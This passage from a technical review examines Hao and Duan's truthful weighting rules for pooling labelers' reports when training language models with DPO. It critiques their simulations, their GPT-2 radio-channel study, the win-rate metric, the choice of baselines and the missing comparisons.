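A developer who can make a second query per round avoids much of the conflict between exploring and exploiting. The system can use one report as the training label and collect the other from a labeler chosen uniformly at random, solely to measure that labeler's accuracy. Each labeler is then equally likely to have a report graded in each round, so no estimated error exceeds N, and exploration no longer lowers the quality of the training labels. Komiyama and colleagues note that an additional report per round can mitigate the T^(2/3) factor.

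Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, studied how to choose a group of labelers of fixed size in each round, and measured regret against the best fixed group. They showed that treating every possible group as a single labeler and applying an existing rule is neither efficient nor effective. Choosing 5 labelers from 50, for example, gives more than two million possible groups. They instead designed truthful rules with sublinear regret that exploit the structure of the problem. These rules cover groups whose value is the sum of the members' individual values, and groups with diminishing returns, where each new member adds less as the group grows. Diminishing returns are likely in Hao and Duan's traffic example, since a second driver on the same stretch of road tells the system little that the first did not.

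## Tests on fine-tuned language models

Hao and Duan's theorems are about the accuracy of pooled reports, which matters only if it leads to a better model. Their 2024 paper tests the weighting rule in simulations, and their 2026 paper adds simulations and a study that trains language models on the pooled reports.

### Simulated labelers

In their 2024 simulations, Hao and Duan used DPO to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts. They randomly generated the checked outcomes and each labeler's belief about every pair of summaries, with 50 pairs per round, instead of using human labelers. In a run with five labelers and 100 rounds, the more accurate labelers ended with more weight. In a comparison with 100 labelers, the rule's average regret fell towards zero as the number of rounds grew, while the average regret of equal averaging and the median stayed above zero.

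The summaries had no effect on these results, because the simulation generated the beliefs and outcomes without using them. Hao and Duan report only weights and regret, not whether the summaries improved. Their account of the simulation seems incomplete. If every belief were a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the outcome, each labeler would have an expected squared error of 0.33, and the average of 100 labelers would have an error of 0.25. Equal averaging would then beat the best labeler after the first few rounds, and its regret would be negative. Since the reported regret is positive, some labelers must have been more accurate than that, but Hao and Duan don't say how accurate.

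The 2026 simulations are more specific. Hao and Duan gave each of five labelers a range for how far their beliefs are from the outcome, with 20 pairs per round. The last two columns of the table show the influence shares that the update rule implies at the recommended step sizes:

| Labeler | Distance from the outcome | Average squared error | Share in the last of 20 rounds | Share in the last of 500 rounds |
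|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.003 | 66% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.36 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.49 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.64 | 2% | under 0.1% |

In the paper's 500-round simulation, labeler 1's share rose above 0.9, which by this calculation takes about 190 rounds. When the system could query only one labeler per round, the share came close to 0.8 within 2,500 rounds. With these settings, the minimum weight given to every labeler caps the share at 0.85.

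This panel makes the best labeler easy to find. Labeler 1 is almost perfect, labeler 2 is close to guessing, and the other three favor the wrong response every time. A majority vote would always be wrong, and equal averaging would almost always be wrong. A real panel would probably have several fairly good labelers, who would be much harder to tell apart.

Hao and Duan also varied the panel size from 5 to 25 labelers. Average regret still fell towards zero, but more slowly with larger panels, especially with one report per round. This agrees with the regret bounds. Under full feedback, they imply that a panel of 25 needs twice as many rounds as a panel of five to reach a given average regret. With one report per round, it needs ten times as many.

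### Training GPT-2 on radio data

The language model study uses GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model receives a prompt about a short stretch of radio signal and classifies the channel as busy or idle. The labelers are radio receivers, each of which gives a probability that the channel is busy. The study has 20 rounds, each with 20,000 items for training and 5,000 for testing.

Hao and Duan used DPO to train a separate copy of GPT-2 for each pooling rule. They trained only the LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and its adapters have about 0.3 million. Hao and Duan took a model's answer to be whichever word, BUSY or IDLE, it gave the higher probability.

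With full feedback, the baselines were EM, Hedge, the median, Liu and Etesami's weighted voting, and a Bayesian rule that estimates each labeler's accuracy. With one report per round, EXP3 replaced Hedge, and the median used three reports. The tests did not include equal averaging, although the 2024 paper calls it current practice.

Hao and Duan's rules had the highest win rate in every comparison, and the median came second. Liu and Etesami's method and the Bayesian rule did about as well as EM and Hedge. The ranking was the same for all four sizes of GPT-2. With 15 or 25 labelers instead of five, the win rate of Hao and Duan's rules fell slightly with full feedback and more with one report per round, but it stayed above the median's. The paper gives the win rates only in graphs.

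The extra computation is negligible. Hao and Duan calculate that with 50 labelers and 20 pairs per round, each labeler would send 80 bytes and the system would need about 4,000 arithmetic operations to pool the reports and update the weights. Training the language model takes up almost all of the computation.

It is unclear where the labelers' beliefs came from. Hao and Duan write that the original dataset includes probabilistic beliefs from receivers of varying quality. But in *DeepSense*, Uvaydov, D'Oro and colleagues describe collecting the data with four transmitters and one receiver, and they don't mention beliefs from several receivers. Hao and Duan may have used a later version of the dataset or generated the beliefs themselves. They must have created at least some of the labelers for the panels of 15 and 25, since the original experiment had only five radios.

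### What the win rate leaves out

Hao and Duan define win rate as the share of test items that the trained model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong, whereas the term usually means how often a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Their measure counts the errors that training fixed but not those it introduced.

Suppose the original model is right on 60 of 100 items. One trained model fixes 30 of the 40 errors and makes no new ones, so it is right on 90 items and has a win rate of 30%. Another always gives the opposite of the original model's answer. It is right on only 40 items, but its win rate is 40%, the highest possible.

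This could be a problem in the GPT-2 study. Uvaydov and colleagues collected almost equal numbers of samples for every combination of busy and idle channels, so each channel is busy about half the time. An untrained GPT-2 may well prefer the same word for nearly every prompt. If the untrained model always answered BUSY, a model that had only learned to answer IDLE every time would have a win rate of about 50%, the same as a perfect model.

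Hao and Duan also say that training GPT-2 on labels from EM or Hedge made it worse. The win rate can't show a decline, because it is never negative and the original model's win rate against itself is zero. To support the claim, they would need to report the share of correct answers before and after training.

Win rates are also hard to compare across model sizes. Hao and Duan found that win rates fell slightly as GPT-2 got larger, and they attribute this to the larger original models making fewer errors. Training then has fewer errors to fix, so the win rate can fall even if the trained model becomes more accurate.

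### Twenty rounds

The GPT-2 study ran for 20 rounds, but with five labelers the regret bound is informative only with at least 116 rounds, so the theorem doesn't explain any success in the study.

The rule can still shift influence in that time, but the size of the shift depends on the labelers. With the five simulated labelers in the table, the best one's share of influence would reach 66% by the last round. If the best labeler's squared error were 0.1 and the others' were 0.2, its share would rise only from 20% to about 30%.

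The problem is worse with one report per round. At the recommended settings for five labelers and 20 rounds, the floor parameter $\beta$ is 0.48, so no labeler's share can exceed 34%. With the simulated panel, the best labeler would end with about 22%, so the system would still query labelers almost at random. For 15 and 25 labelers, the formula gives a $\beta$ of 1.08 and 1.52 respectively, but the rule requires a value below 1. Above 1, a labeler's weight would rise with each error. Hao and Duan presumably used other settings for these panels, but they don't say which.

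Another reason for the small number of rounds is that Hao and Duan's rule treats each round's whole batch of reports as a single observation and makes one small adjustment. After the first round, the system has 20,000 checked reports from each labeler, enough to estimate a labeler's average squared error to within 0.01 if the items are roughly independent. A system that simply followed the labeler with the lowest error so far could identify a clearly better labeler after that round.

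### Whether the baselines faced realistic misreports

Hao and Duan attribute the poor results of most baselines to strategic misreporting, but the paper doesn't explain how the simulated labelers chose their false reports. A fair test would have labelers submit the reports that benefit them most under each aggregation rule.

Under Hedge, those reports are almost honest. At the step size recommended for five labelers and 20 rounds, a labeler who believes 0.7 would do best to report about 0.72 if each round had a single pair, and 0.700001 if each round had 20,000 independent pairs. Hedge should therefore produce nearly the same labels as the truthful rule. With the simulated panel, the best labeler's share in the last round would be 64% under Hedge and 66% under the truthful rule. If the two trained models differed greatly, Hedge's labelers probably exaggerated far more than was in their interest.

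The 2026 simulations have the same problem. In a comparison with 50 labelers, Hao and Duan gave Hedge the same step size as their rule and found that Hedge's average regret didn't fall as the number of rounds grew. But with honest reports, Hedge's average regret is at most 0.066 after 1,000 rounds and 0.021 after 10,000, and the slight exaggeration that benefits a labeler would barely change these limits. In their lemma about Hedge, Hao and Duan claim only that it isn't truthful.

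Even extreme exaggeration wouldn't explain the result if the 50 labelers resembled the five in the table. If all five rounded their beliefs to 0 or 1, Labeler 1 would be exactly right every time. In a 500-round run, Hedge would then give that labeler 90% of the influence after about 90 rounds, sooner than with honest reports.

The other baselines raise different questions:

- **EM:** Labelers gain by copying the majority, but separate radio receivers would have to coordinate to agree on an answer regardless of the signal.
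- **The median:** The 2026 paper describes it as a way to get truthful reports. In discussing the GPT-2 results, however, Hao and Duan partly credit their rule's lead over the median to its truthful reports.
- **Liu and Etesami's method:** With only two possible answers, busy and idle, labelers who want weight have a reason to vote honestly. Liu and Etesami also didn't design the method to produce preference labels for training.

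The ranking may therefore largely reflect how much misreporting Hao and Duan assumed under each rule. They could check this by running every rule twice, once with honest labelers and once with labelers who misreport in their own interest. The first run would show which rule learns fastest, and the second would show how much accuracy each rule loses when labelers misreport.

### Training on the outcomes themselves

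The GPT-2 study also doesn't compare its method with ignoring the labelers and training the next model on the correct answers, which the system knows for all 20,000 training items by the end of each round. Hao and Duan say they use labelers because outcomes arrive too late, but a delay of one round matters only if the relationship between the signal and the correct answer changes quickly. Uvaydov and colleagues collected the data on two days with the same kind of equipment, so last round's answers would probably have been good training data for the next round.

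Uvaydov and colleagues had already trained a small neural network on correct answers from this dataset. It had 15,108 parameters, about a twentieth of the number in GPT-2's adapters. Of the channels it classified as busy, 98% were busy, and it detected 97% of all busy channels. GPT-2 works from a text prompt rather than the raw signal, so the tasks aren't identical. Without accuracy figures for the GPT-2 models, we can't tell whether any of them came close to these results.

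### People and current models

Neither of Hao and Duan's papers tests the rule on human labelers or a current language model. In the GPT-2 study, the model chooses between two fixed words, so training amounts to building a classifier. The full protocol is more complicated because each round's model writes the responses that labelers judge next. The study also doesn't test whether better weights improve a model's open-ended answers, which a developer would want to know.

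Two experiments described earlier partly fill this gap. Freeman and colleagues' football test used real people's forecasts but no language model, and Huang and colleagues trained larger models on human labels but didn't study strategic labelers. Neither team told people that their accuracy would determine their future influence and then trained a model on their reports. Hao and Duan don't mention such a study in their 2026 review of related work.
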